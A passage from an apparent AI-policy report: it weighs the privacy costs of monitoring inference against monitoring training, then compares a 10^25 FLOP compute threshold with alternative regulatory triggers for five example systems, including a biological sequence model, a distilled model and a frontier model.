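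Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training does. A cloud company can identify the few customers that rent thousands of chips for months without learning much about anyone else. Monitoring inference means handling enormous numbers of requests, some of which reveal people's medical, legal or personal problems. Rules on inference are therefore more promising as a way to address a short list of serious hazards on services that companies host themselves than as a general replacement for training thresholds.

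### The five test cases

The table below compares the $10^{25}$ FLOP line with the alternatives. It assumes that the biological, distilled and frontier models deserve at least a closer look, and that the chess engine and the cheap assistant don't. The efficiency trigger is for running cost, and the overall score uses GPT-4o as its reference.

The training-compute trigger covers no models unnecessarily, but it misses the biological model and the distilled one. Lowering the threshold to $10^{23}$ FLOP would cover both if the rule applied regardless of what a model produces, but it would also cover weather models, chess programs with large training runs and many low-cost assistants. Hazard tests have the fewest errors in the table, if someone runs them.

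| System | Training compute | Breadth | Resource efficiency | Performance: overall score | Performance: hazard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman chess engine | Rightly exempt | Rightly exempt | Caught needlessly | Rightly exempt | Rightly exempt |
| Large model of biological sequences | Missed | Missed, unless each genomic task counts separately | Missed | Missed | Caught, if someone tests it for biological hazards |
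| Cheap assistant for easy tasks | Rightly exempt | Caught needlessly | Caught needlessly | Rightly exempt | Rightly exempt |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught, if it matches the reference model | Caught, if it has a dangerous skill |
| Frontier language model | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
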